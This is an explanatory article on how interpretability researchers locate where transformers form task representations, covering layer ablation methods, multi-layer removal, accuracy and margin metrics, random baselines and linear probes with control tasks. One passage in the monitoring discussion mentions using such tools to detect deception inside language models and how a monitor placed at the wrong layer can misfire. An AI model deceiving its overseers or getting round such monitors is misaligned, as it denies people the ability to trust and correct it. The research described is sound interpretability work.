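# Where transformer models form task-relevant representations: removing attention layer by layer, and redundancy in depth

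## What a transformer layer does and what it means for a representation to form

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, which share the same design but have different weights. A token is a word or piece of a word in a language model, and usually a small square patch of the picture in an image model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

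Somewhere in its layers, a transformer turns the input into what the task needs, such as the class of an object in a photograph or whether a review is favourable. Researchers call this internal encoding a representation and want to know at which layer it forms. One way to find out is to remove a part of the network at different depths and see where accuracy falls. But accuracy can hold up for several reasons. The removed part may have been doing nothing useful, another part may have done the same work, or later parts may have made up for the loss. Before running such a test, researchers also need to define "formed", because "the representation has formed by layer 12" has at least three meanings, and a network can satisfy one of them many layers before another.

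### One input, layer by layer

Suppose the input is "not a good film". The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding. The starting vector for "good" is the same in every sentence, so it carries no context, as *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) points out.

From there on, the network keeps one running vector per token, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named these vectors the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

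A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer, also called the MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Write $h_l$ for the residual stream on entry to layer $l$. Then the layer makes two updates, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out in this form:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

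$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Norm rescales each token's vector to a standard size. It acts on the copy that enters the sublayer and leaves the stream itself alone, which is why the design goes by the name pre-normalisation. If $a_l$ and $m_l$ stand for the outputs of the two sublayers, the stream at the end of a model with $L$ layers is just a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

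Deleting one sublayer removes one term from this sum, and the rest of the vector still gets through, so the network may survive the loss. But each sublayer computes its term from the stream that enters it, so deleting one term also changes the later ones. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints of components that do this by adding its negative.

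An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every token's normalised stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $t$, the head compares the query of $t$ with the keys of the tokens it may attend to, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$A_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_i A_{t,i}\, v_i$$

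Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back to the width of the stream. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind most chatbots, $i$ runs only over $t$ and the tokens before it, so "good" can take in information from an earlier "not", but not the reverse. In encoders and most image models, every token can attend to every other.

Normalisation and the feed-forward sublayer act on each position separately, so attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another. *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact in its method for tracing data through language models. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) point out more specifically that earlier tokens enter a decoder layer's computation only through the keys and values. Elhage and colleagues explain that a transformer with no layers, and therefore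 no attention, can predict the next token only from the current one. It might learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A token's vector can gain information about other tokens only through attention. If an experimenter blocks attention in every layer after layer $k$, the vector at $k$ already holds all the information about other tokens that it will ever have. The feed-forward sublayers in later layers can still transform that information, and may need to.

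Real models depart from these equations. The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, so the stream was no longer a plain sum of the updates. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-normalisation as the current standard, because it makes training more stable. Gemma 2, a family of open models, normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, which keeps the updates additive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse this design in *Peri-LN*. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also pass information along the sequence, so blocking attention in those models doesn't isolate a token from the others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, with learned mixing between them. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) train and study a small model of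 this type, and warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

### Reading out a class

After the last layer, a linear map called the final classifier turns the residual stream into scores. In a decoder, it produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the prediction comes from the last token of the prompt, the only position that can attend to the whole text. To get a sentiment label, a researcher has to phrase the task as next-token prediction. For example, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, appended "Review Sentiment:" to one-sentence film reviews and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".

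Image models and text encoders usually work differently. Many add a class token to the sequence, an extra token with the same starting vector for every input. It collects information from the patches or words through attention, and the final classifier takes only its vector as input. Others average the final vectors of all the tokens and classify the average, which is called pooling. A model with a class token needs attention to gather the evidence into one vector by the last layer. Pooling does part of this gathering by averaging, so each patch can contribute directly and no single token has to hold all the evidence. Some models also process the final vector further after the last layer. For example, CLIP, which matches images with captions, normalises it and projects it into a space that images and text share, as *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) describes.

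The layer at which a representation forms can depend on which token's vector the read-out uses. By the middle of the network, the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear may already contain a lot of information about the dog, while the class token's vector still contains very little.

### Three meanings of "formed"

A property is decodable at layer $k$ if a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's vectors, can recover it on new inputs. Decodability is the easiest evidence of a representation to obtain, but also the weakest, because the model may not use the property. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer that extracts a digit of a number in a given base. Intermediate quantities that a sensible algorithm would compute were decodable in plausible places, but the answer did not depend on them there, and some were highly decodable even before training. Similarly,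 *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that nesting depth was decodable early in tiny two-layer models, but deleting it had almost no effect.

A representation is settled at layer $k$ if blocking attention in all later layers no longer lowers task accuracy. Let $\mathrm{Acc}(k)$ be the accuracy after blocking attention in every layer above $k$. The settling depth is the smallest $k$ from which $\mathrm{Acc}(k)$ stays within a chosen tolerance of the intact model's accuracy. The feed-forward sublayers above $k$ still process a settled representation, and the vector may be in a form that neither a probe nor the final classifier could decode yet. The settling depth depends on the task as well as the model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that skipping attention in the upper layers barely reduced accuracy on questions about capital cities, but reduced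 it to chance on sums of single digits, whichever layer they started from.

The network uses a property at layer $k$ if changing it there changes the output. This use starts at one layer and stops at a later one. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave models the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. The answer became Paris when they did this in the lower layers, but stayed Rome in roughly the top third, presumably because attention had already carried the country to the end of the prompt and nothing after that depended on the vectors at "Italy".

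Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that decodability and causal influence can differ within one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer image model with a class token to count black shapes on a blank grid. By the middle layers, a probe on the class token could recover the count more than 90% of the time. But when they replaced that token's vector with one from an image with a different count, the prediction changed to match only in the final layers. They tentatively suggest that attention was still adding information from the patches, which would override the transplant. In that case, the count was decodable in the class token well before it was settled there. The reverse was true of the patches that contained shapes. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total from them, but transplanting them could change the answer. This is one model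 on one synthetic task, and transplanting patches in the middle layers did not reliably restore the correct count in images with more shapes, but the results are enough to show that probing and transplanting cannot replace each other.

### "Not a good film"

When a decoder processes the prompt "It was not a good film. Review sentiment:", the starting vector for "good" is favourable because the embedding table has only one entry for the word. For the model to reach an unfavourable verdict, attention must bring in "not", some component must combine the two, and the result must reach the last token.

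Tigges and colleagues observed part of this process in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They found a direction in the residual stream that separates favourable from unfavourable words, then tracked negated words along it, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between layers 1 and 10, the representation at the negated word moved from one side to the other in 78% to 100% of 27 examples, depending on which of five methods they used to find the direction. A sentiment probe at layer 1 would have done well on plain reviews but misclassified negated ones.

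For a larger model, the best depth estimates come from Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026). *How Language Models Process Negation* studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The prompts were factual ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a"), so applying the paper's numbers to a film review is a guess. The order of events probably carries over better than the exact layers.

By layer 4, a linear classifier on the negated word's vector could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether "not" came before it. This shows that information about "not" has reached the word, but not that the network has computed what "not good" means or that the last token has received anything. Zhou and colleagues then restricted the last token's attention, a few layers at a time, to itself and the first token. Accuracy dropped sharply when the restricted layers were around layer 14. The attention outputs there already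 pointed towards the composed meaning. For "not gas", they pointed towards words like "solid". In the film example, this is where attention would carry "bad" to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward sublayers from roughly layer 17 to layer 25 then helped turn the composed meaning into an answer.

Restricting attention in much later layers made little difference to the negated prompts, though around layer 17 it helped. The intact model preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of negated prompts, against 95.2% of positive ones, even though the negation shifted its scores in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Cutting off the last token's attention in every layer from a well-chosen one in the second half of the stack to the top raised the 50.5% to 67.8%. So by the definition above the representation was settled by then, but some of the later attention sublayers were pushing the model towards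 the wrong answer.

In the film review, the negation might be decodable at "good" by layer 4, used there until about layer 14, and settled at the last token somewhere past the middle of the model. Researchers who report different ones of these as the depth at which the model "understands" the sentence will disagree, even if they all did their experiments correctly.

A claim about where a representation forms has to specify the token as well as the layer, because in longer reviews the representation of sentiment doesn't stay on the words that express it. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, classified correctly, and deleted the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Deleting it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full drop, even though commas express no sentiment.

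### What depends on the answer

One practical reason to choose a particular layer is monitoring. Tigges and colleagues hope that tools like theirs will eventually help detect deception inside language models, and such a monitor has to read from some layer. The property it tracks must be decodable there, but if the network doesn't use that property, the monitor can raise alarms about something that doesn't affect the output. If the layer is too early, the monitor can miss a negation such as "not".

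Editing a model's internal state, to correct a fact or change its tone, works only at a layer and token where the network still uses the property being edited. A probe can't show whether the network still uses it. In the experiment with Italy and France, the same replacement changed the answer in the lower layers but had no effect near the top.

Removing attention from the upper layers saves computation and memory. To do it safely, an engineer needs to know that the representation is already settled for the tasks users will bring. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same removal severely reduced performance on mathematics.

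## Ways to remove a component and what each one measures

Whether a layer looks expendable depends on the task, as the losses on mathematics show. It also depends on what the experimenter replaces the layer with, which other layers they remove, and which outcome they measure. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion about the same layer of the same model.

### What to put in its place

The residual stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, so removing a sublayer means choosing what to add in place of its output. Let $a(x)$ be the sublayer's output on input $x$, and let $X'$ be another input drawn at random from a dataset $D$. The formulas omit the token index. Most studies use one of four replacements.

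| Method | What replaces $a(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What does the model lose if it skips the sublayer? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[a(X')]$ | What does it lose if the sublayer gives the same average output for every input? |
| Resample ablation | $a(X')$ | What does it lose if the output belongs to some other input? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$, the constant with the lowest expected loss | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from the sublayer about this input? |

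*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average and a deviation from it, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, the part that varies with the input. If an attention sublayer adds almost the same large vector to every token, whatever the text, zero ablation might ruin the model's performance even though the sublayer contributes very little information about the text.

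Zero ablation is the natural test for an engineer who wants to delete the sublayer, because the shortened model will skip it too, although adding a stored mean vector would take almost no compute. But zero ablation also removes the sublayer's average output, which confuses the result for a researcher who wants to know where a representation forms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

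The choice between replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their average matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to remove the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical distinction, then compared the drops in performance. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. Much interpretability work uses GPT-2, so it's worth checking which replacement a GPT-2 result relies on.

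The mean also depends on the dataset. If $D$ contains only film reviews, the average output keeps the features that all film reviews share, so mean ablation can't identify a layer that detects whether a text is a review. The mean can also preserve information about a single prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 prompts, but pooled the later positions because the mean at a position that only the longest prompt reaches is that prompt's own activation. They also left the first position unablated. It holds a padding token that is the same for every input, and attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

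Resample ablation has the advantage that the replacement is an output the sublayer really produces. But it is a larger change than mean ablation. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(X') - a(X) \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(X) - \mu \rVert^2,$$

so the typical disturbance is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared the two methods on 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention with state-space layers. Both methods ranked the blocks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none.

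Resampling an output can also give the later layers false evidence. For example, replacing the attention output for an unfavourable review with that for a favourable one removes correct evidence and adds evidence for the wrong class. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Suppose a model has two possible inputs, one for each class, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component provides no information, the model should give each class a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component provides its output for the other input, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong class, and the loss is infinite.

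Researchers can limit spoofing by choosing the other input by hand, a method called counterfactual ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations taken from "The Louvre is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the swap affects components that process the landmark but not those that only respond to an English sentence about a location. The prompts must match token for token, which makes negation hard to test. Li and Janson note that "Paris is not a city" has one more token than "Paris is a city", so every activation after "not" comes from the wrong word. The same would happen with "not a good film".

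Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, searches for the least misleading constant. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output, $M(x; v)$ its output when $v$ replaces $a(x)$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. Then

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; v),\, M(X)\big).$$

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses those constants give, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the input, so any damage they do beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

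That extra damage accounted for most of the measured loss. Li and Janson tested the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. So for a typical component, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from the extra damage rather than from missing information.

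Finding $a^*$ requires training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and optimises it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss no longer falls. Li and Janson concede that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. A small loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that the rest of the network can perform the task without the component's information about the input, but not that the original model didn't use the component.

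### Inputs that later layers never met in training

Every sublayer after the removed one receives an altered stream, and its output may change in ways unrelated to the task. Suppose the stream at some token consists of a constant part of length 8, which an earlier attention sublayer adds to every input, and a perpendicular part of length 6 that varies with the input. The total length is 10, so normalisation to length 1 shrinks the varying part to 0.6. If zero ablation removes the sublayer that adds the constant part, the varying part has length 1.0 after normalisation, two thirds more than before, and the constant part is missing. The later weights were not trained on such a stream. Later attention heads also compute different queries and keys from it, so they may attend to different tokens.

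Mean ablation would keep the constant, but it can also put the model in an unfamiliar state. If a sublayer adds $+3$ along some direction for favourable reviews and $-3$ for unfavourable ones, the mean is 0, which no review produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues (2022) with the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can occur. This is the argument for using activations from real inputs instead.

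Real activations don't completely solve the problem, because the rest of the stream still comes from the original input. Li and Janson observe that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that would never arise naturally. They think it is too strict to require natural combinations, because an unnatural one does no harm if the later computation processes it like the original. Even a natural combination can give misleading results.

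Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, offer some evidence that disturbances of this kind disrupt later heads. They used the same task of completing a sentence with a name, also in GPT-2 small. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the repeated name with the other one makes a normal sentence with a different answer, and the heads worked as usual with the roles of the names reversed. When Zhang and Nanda instead added random noise to the repeated name's embedding, the heads split their attention between the two names, giving 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other.

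The damage from noise was also harder to undo. When Zhang and Nanda restored the original outputs of the earlier heads that steer the copying, the model regained its full preference for the correct name after the name swap, but about half of it after the noise. They call the evidence tentative, and adding noise to the embeddings is not the same as removing a sublayer, but they extend the warning to ablations.

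Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training, which prepares the later layers for missing inputs. As Li and Janson note, it also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, so it can create the redundancy that a researcher then finds. Dropout also can't help with a model that has already been trained without it.

A drop in accuracy after zero ablation is weak evidence that the sublayer supplied useful information, since the abrupt change in the input to later layers might explain the drop by itself. Unchanged accuracy is more informative, because a model that still answers correctly doesn't need that sublayer for those answers, at least while the other sublayers remain in place.

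### How many layers to remove at once

That last condition is why the choice of layers matters. Number the layers of a model from 1 to $L$. There are four common designs:

- One layer at a time. The experimenter removes the chosen sublayer from layer $k$ alone, measures the damage, restores it and moves on to the next layer. This tests whether the model needs layer $k$ while every other layer is intact.
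- The $n$ lowest-scoring layers. The experimenter gives every layer an importance score, then removes the $n$ layers with the lowest scores together. The score can be the damage from removing the layer alone or something cheaper, such as how little the sublayer turns the residual stream. Increasing $n$ shows how much of the model can go.
- A window of layers. The experimenter removes layers $k$ to $k + w - 1$ together and slides the window along the stack. This can reveal work that several neighbouring layers share.
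- Removal from layer $k$ upward. The experimenter removes the sublayer from layers $k$ to $L$. If the sublayer is attention and accuracy holds, the representation was already settled at the end of layer $k - 1$.

In the last three designs, the combined effect rarely equals the sum of the individual effects. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks from MambaVision-T, its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell by 20.6 percentage points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Zhang and Nanda found a similar pattern in a language model, GPT-2 XL, when they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt and then restored feed-forward outputs. The peak effect of restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the corresponding sum of single-layer effects. An effect from a whole window therefore doesn't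 show that any particular layer in it matters.

### A six-layer example

An invented six-layer model shows how the designs can give different results. Attention in layer 1 gathers evidence that attention in layers 2 and 4 depends on. Layers 2 and 4 then each add 1 to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The answer counts as correct if the margin exceeds 0.5. Attention in layers 3, 5 and 6 contributes nothing, and no layer compensates for the loss of another, though layers in real models sometimes do.

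| Attention removed from | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 2 | Right |
| Layer 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Layer 2 | 1 | Right |
| Layer 4 | 1 | Right |
| Layer 3, 5 or 6 | 2 | Right |
| Layers 2 and 4 | 0 | Wrong |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 1 | Right |
| Layers 2 to 6 | 0 | Wrong |

Layers 2 and 4 make all of the direct contribution to the answer, and the model can no longer answer correctly when both are removed. An experimenter who removes one layer at a time and looks only at accuracy will miss this and conclude that only layer 1 of the six is important.

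Removing attention from layer 3 upward leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the margin. Accuracy doesn't change because the answer is already past the threshold by the end of layer 2, though attention in layer 4 still adds to the margin. The representation therefore counts as settled after layer 2 when measured by accuracy, but only after layer 4 when measured by the margin.

The other designs have similar problems. Removing windows of two layers does not reveal the joint role of layers 2 and 4, because no such window contains both, but a window of three does. When the experimenter removes the $n$ lowest-scoring layers, the result depends on the score. If the score is the accuracy lost when each layer is removed alone, layers 2 to 6 tie at zero, so the first two removed could be layers 5 and 6, which keeps the answer right, or layers 2 and 4, which does not. If the score is the margin lost,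 layers 3, 5 and 6 are removed first, leaving a margin of 2. Removing layer 2 or layer 4 next still leaves the answer right, so the experimenter could report that four of the six attention sublayers are redundant, although one of those four supplied half the margin.

Even the drops in margin from removing each layer separately don't sum to the model's margin. Removing layer 1 lowers the margin by 2, and removing layer 2 or layer 4 lowers it by 1 each, which adds up to 4 in a model whose margin is only 2. The sum is too large because it counts evidence from layer 1 again when layers 2 and 4 use it.

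If layers 2 and 4 instead do the same job, either one alone produces the full margin of 2, and having both adds nothing. Removing either still leaves accuracy unchanged, and removing both still makes the model fail. Accuracy is therefore the same for the two models in every row of the table, but the margin differs. When layer 2 is removed, the margin falls from 2 to 1 in the original model and stays at 2 in the changed one. So when a removal doesn't reduce accuracy, another layer may do the same job, or the model may have had more margin than it needed.

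Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two attention heads are equivalent, removing either one makes it look unimportant, while removing both has a large effect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, which gives the right output as long as one of its inputs is correct. They recommend running the experiment in reverse, starting from a corrupted input on which neither part works and restoring one part at a time. Restoring either part of an OR gate is then enough to bring back the answer.

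*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a selected group of attention heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With all the other heads zeroed, the model kept 69.9% of its original accuracy. Zeroing only the selected group reduced accuracy by just 5.6%. The group was therefore enough for most of the accuracy, but largely unnecessary when the other heads were active. The paper suggests redundancy as one explanation, but also notes that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

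Real datasets blur the threshold in the six-layer model because the margin varies between inputs. On a difficult input, layers 2 and 4 might add only 0.4 each. The intact model would answer correctly with a margin of 0.8, but removing either layer would reduce the margin to 0.4 and make the answer wrong. Both the settling depth and how redundant layer 4 looks therefore depend on how many difficult inputs the test contains.

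### Accuracy, margin, loss and divergence

Accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes between right and wrong. It's the measure that users care about, and it needs no access to the scores, but it can't detect a loss that stops short of the threshold. The margin can. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, $p_c(x)$ for its probability and $y$ for the correct class. For one input, the alternatives to accuracy are

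$$\text{margin} = s_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} s_c(x), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_y(x),$$

$$\text{divergence} = \sum_c p_c(x) \log \frac{p_c(x)}{\tilde{p}_c(x)},$$

where $\tilde{p}$ stands for the probabilities after ablation.

In language models, researchers often measure the margin between the scores of two specific answers, such as "positive" and "negative". Zhang and Nanda favour this measure for locating components. Suppose a head raises the scores of all names equally. Removing it lowers the probability of "Mary", because words that aren't names gain probability, but it leaves the margin between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. This makes the margin suitable for studying how the model chooses between names, but it can't detect changes that affect both answers equally.

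Measuring probability can also miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, because probability can't go below zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for such heads by copying activations into corrupted prompts, where the correct name started with an average probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could barely lower it. They missed one known harmful head when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the margin.

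Loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its choice. If an ablation halves every score, the margins between scores also halve, so the model becomes less sure of its correct answers, but no answer changes. Kousar and Zia even found that removing one block from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy while raising the average probability of the correct class. To separate choice from confidence, they also recorded the correct class's rank among all 1,000 classes, which stays the same if every score shrinks by the same factor.

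Divergence from the original output requires no labels and uses the whole set of probabilities, so it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of prompts. Li and Janson also prefer it because an ablated model can beat the intact one on a narrow task, and a researcher who selects components by accuracy might then discard parts that the original model uses. But divergence can't be negative, so an improvement increases it just as damage does. Zhou and colleagues improved the answers to negated prompts by cutting off late attention, which would also have increased the divergence.

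Studying depth requires measuring both accuracy and margin. Accuracy can show that a task does not need later attention, but the margin is needed to tell whether that attention was still contributing. A layer whose removal changes neither is a much better candidate for being idle than one whose removal leaves only accuracy unchanged.

Neither measure can detect a behaviour that the inputs don't test. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 28-layer text encoder that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. They then blocked attention from each option's marker token to that option's name in layers 14 to 17. On questions where they had paired each name with another option's description, this cut the share of answers that followed the name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%, so testing those alone would have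 made the connections look redundant.

### Random removal, chance and repeated runs

A drop in performance means little without knowing how much an arbitrary removal would have lowered it. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected 1% of units lowered performance by an average of 7.88%, while mean ablation of randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the random baseline, the 7.88% drop looks like strong evidence that the selected units matter for grammar. Studies that remove the $n$ lowest-scoring layers also need to compare the result with removing $n$ random layers, to test whether the score is better than chance at identifying which layers to remove.

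Ablating random layers can still disturb the residual stream more or less strongly than ablating the chosen ones. Kousar and Zia built a stricter baseline by computing the exact change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffling the entries of that change, and adding the shuffled version instead. This disturbance has the same size and enters at the same point, but is unrelated to what the block computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage probably reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

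In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled ablations did nearly the same damage. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the difference in accuracy was between $-0.044$ and $+0.016$ percentage points, though removing a single block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage to explain. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer with 12 attention layers, real and shuffled damage differed significantly in seven layers. The real ablation did more damage in five of them, which suggests that the model depended on what those layers computed. In the first layer, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. A shuffled change can put large values in entries that are normally small, so this baseline sometimes overstates the harm that any disturbance of that size would do.

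Chance matters because a model with no information about the input still gets some answers right. A sentiment model that falls from 90% to 60% has kept two thirds of its accuracy. If half of the reviews are favourable, guessing gives 50%, so the model has kept only a quarter of its advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{60 - 50}{90 - 50} = 0.25.$$

With four possible answers and the same two accuracies, it would have kept more than half. The baseline can also depend on what replaces the original activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a score whose lowest level is 0 when the replacements are activations from another input, but about 0.5 when they are zeros. The paper therefore doubles the score and subtracts 1 under zero ablation.

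Measuring small differences also takes enough data. For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points. Testing the intact and ablated models on the same questions reduces the noise in the difference, but an experimenter who tries 32 layers and reports the least damaging one will still favour a layer that scored well by chance. Choosing layers on one set of questions and testing them on another avoids this bias. Khan and colleagues selected their layers on two types of question and tested them on two others, where the share of answers that followed the name fell from 75.0% to 19.4%.

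Random choices within the ablation need repeating too. With a single shuffle, real ablation of the first block of Swin-T, another vision transformer, seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than the shuffled version. Over ten shuffles, Kousar and Zia found a difference of 0.32 points.

Repeating an ablation on one trained network can't show whether another training run would give the same result. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned Laya four times on the same data with different random seeds, the share of answers that followed a misplaced name ranged from 47.8% to 58.8% before any ablation. Kousar and Zia had only one released network for each size of MambaVision, so they couldn't measure this variation.

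## Reading each layer without changing the network

An ablation disturbs every layer above it, so part of the damage may have nothing to do with the task. Researchers can avoid this by running the network unchanged, saving the residual stream at each layer, and testing what they can predict from the saved vectors. They can train a linear probe on the vectors, or use the logit lens, which applies the model's own final classifier to them. Either method gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The curve can reflect the representation forming, but it can also rise or stay flat for reasons that have little to do with what the network computes.

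### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a model the verdict on a film review becomes decodable. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect reviews with known labels, $y = 1$ for favourable and $y = 0$ for unfavourable, and set some aside for testing. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, trained on 80% of their examples and tested on the other 20%.
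2. Run every review through the model with its weights frozen, and save one vector $h$ per layer, usually from the last token or the class token.
3. For each layer separately, fit a weight vector $\theta$ and an offset $b$ so that $\hat{p} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$ is close to the label. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the accuracy of each layer's probe on the test reviews.

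The fitting step minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the average loss on the $n$ training reviews and the second penalises large weights. The result is a direction in the residual stream and a threshold along it. A 32-layer model and nine tasks, as in one part of Jin and colleagues' study, require 288 separate probes.

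The test reviews are essential because the vectors are long. Each vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier trained on fewer reviews than that can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples can show that it has memorised its training examples, but not that it has memorised which label goes with each word. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". A probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything about the word's role in the sentence. It will usually be right on new sentences because they reuse the same words.

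Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve like this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data, and relabelled the whole corpus. "Walk" might become an adverb wherever it occurs. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on both sets of labels and took the difference:

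$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

The test model was ELMo, a language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

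Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, and suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity. The same problem applies to transformers, which start from an embedding that contains only the word's identity.

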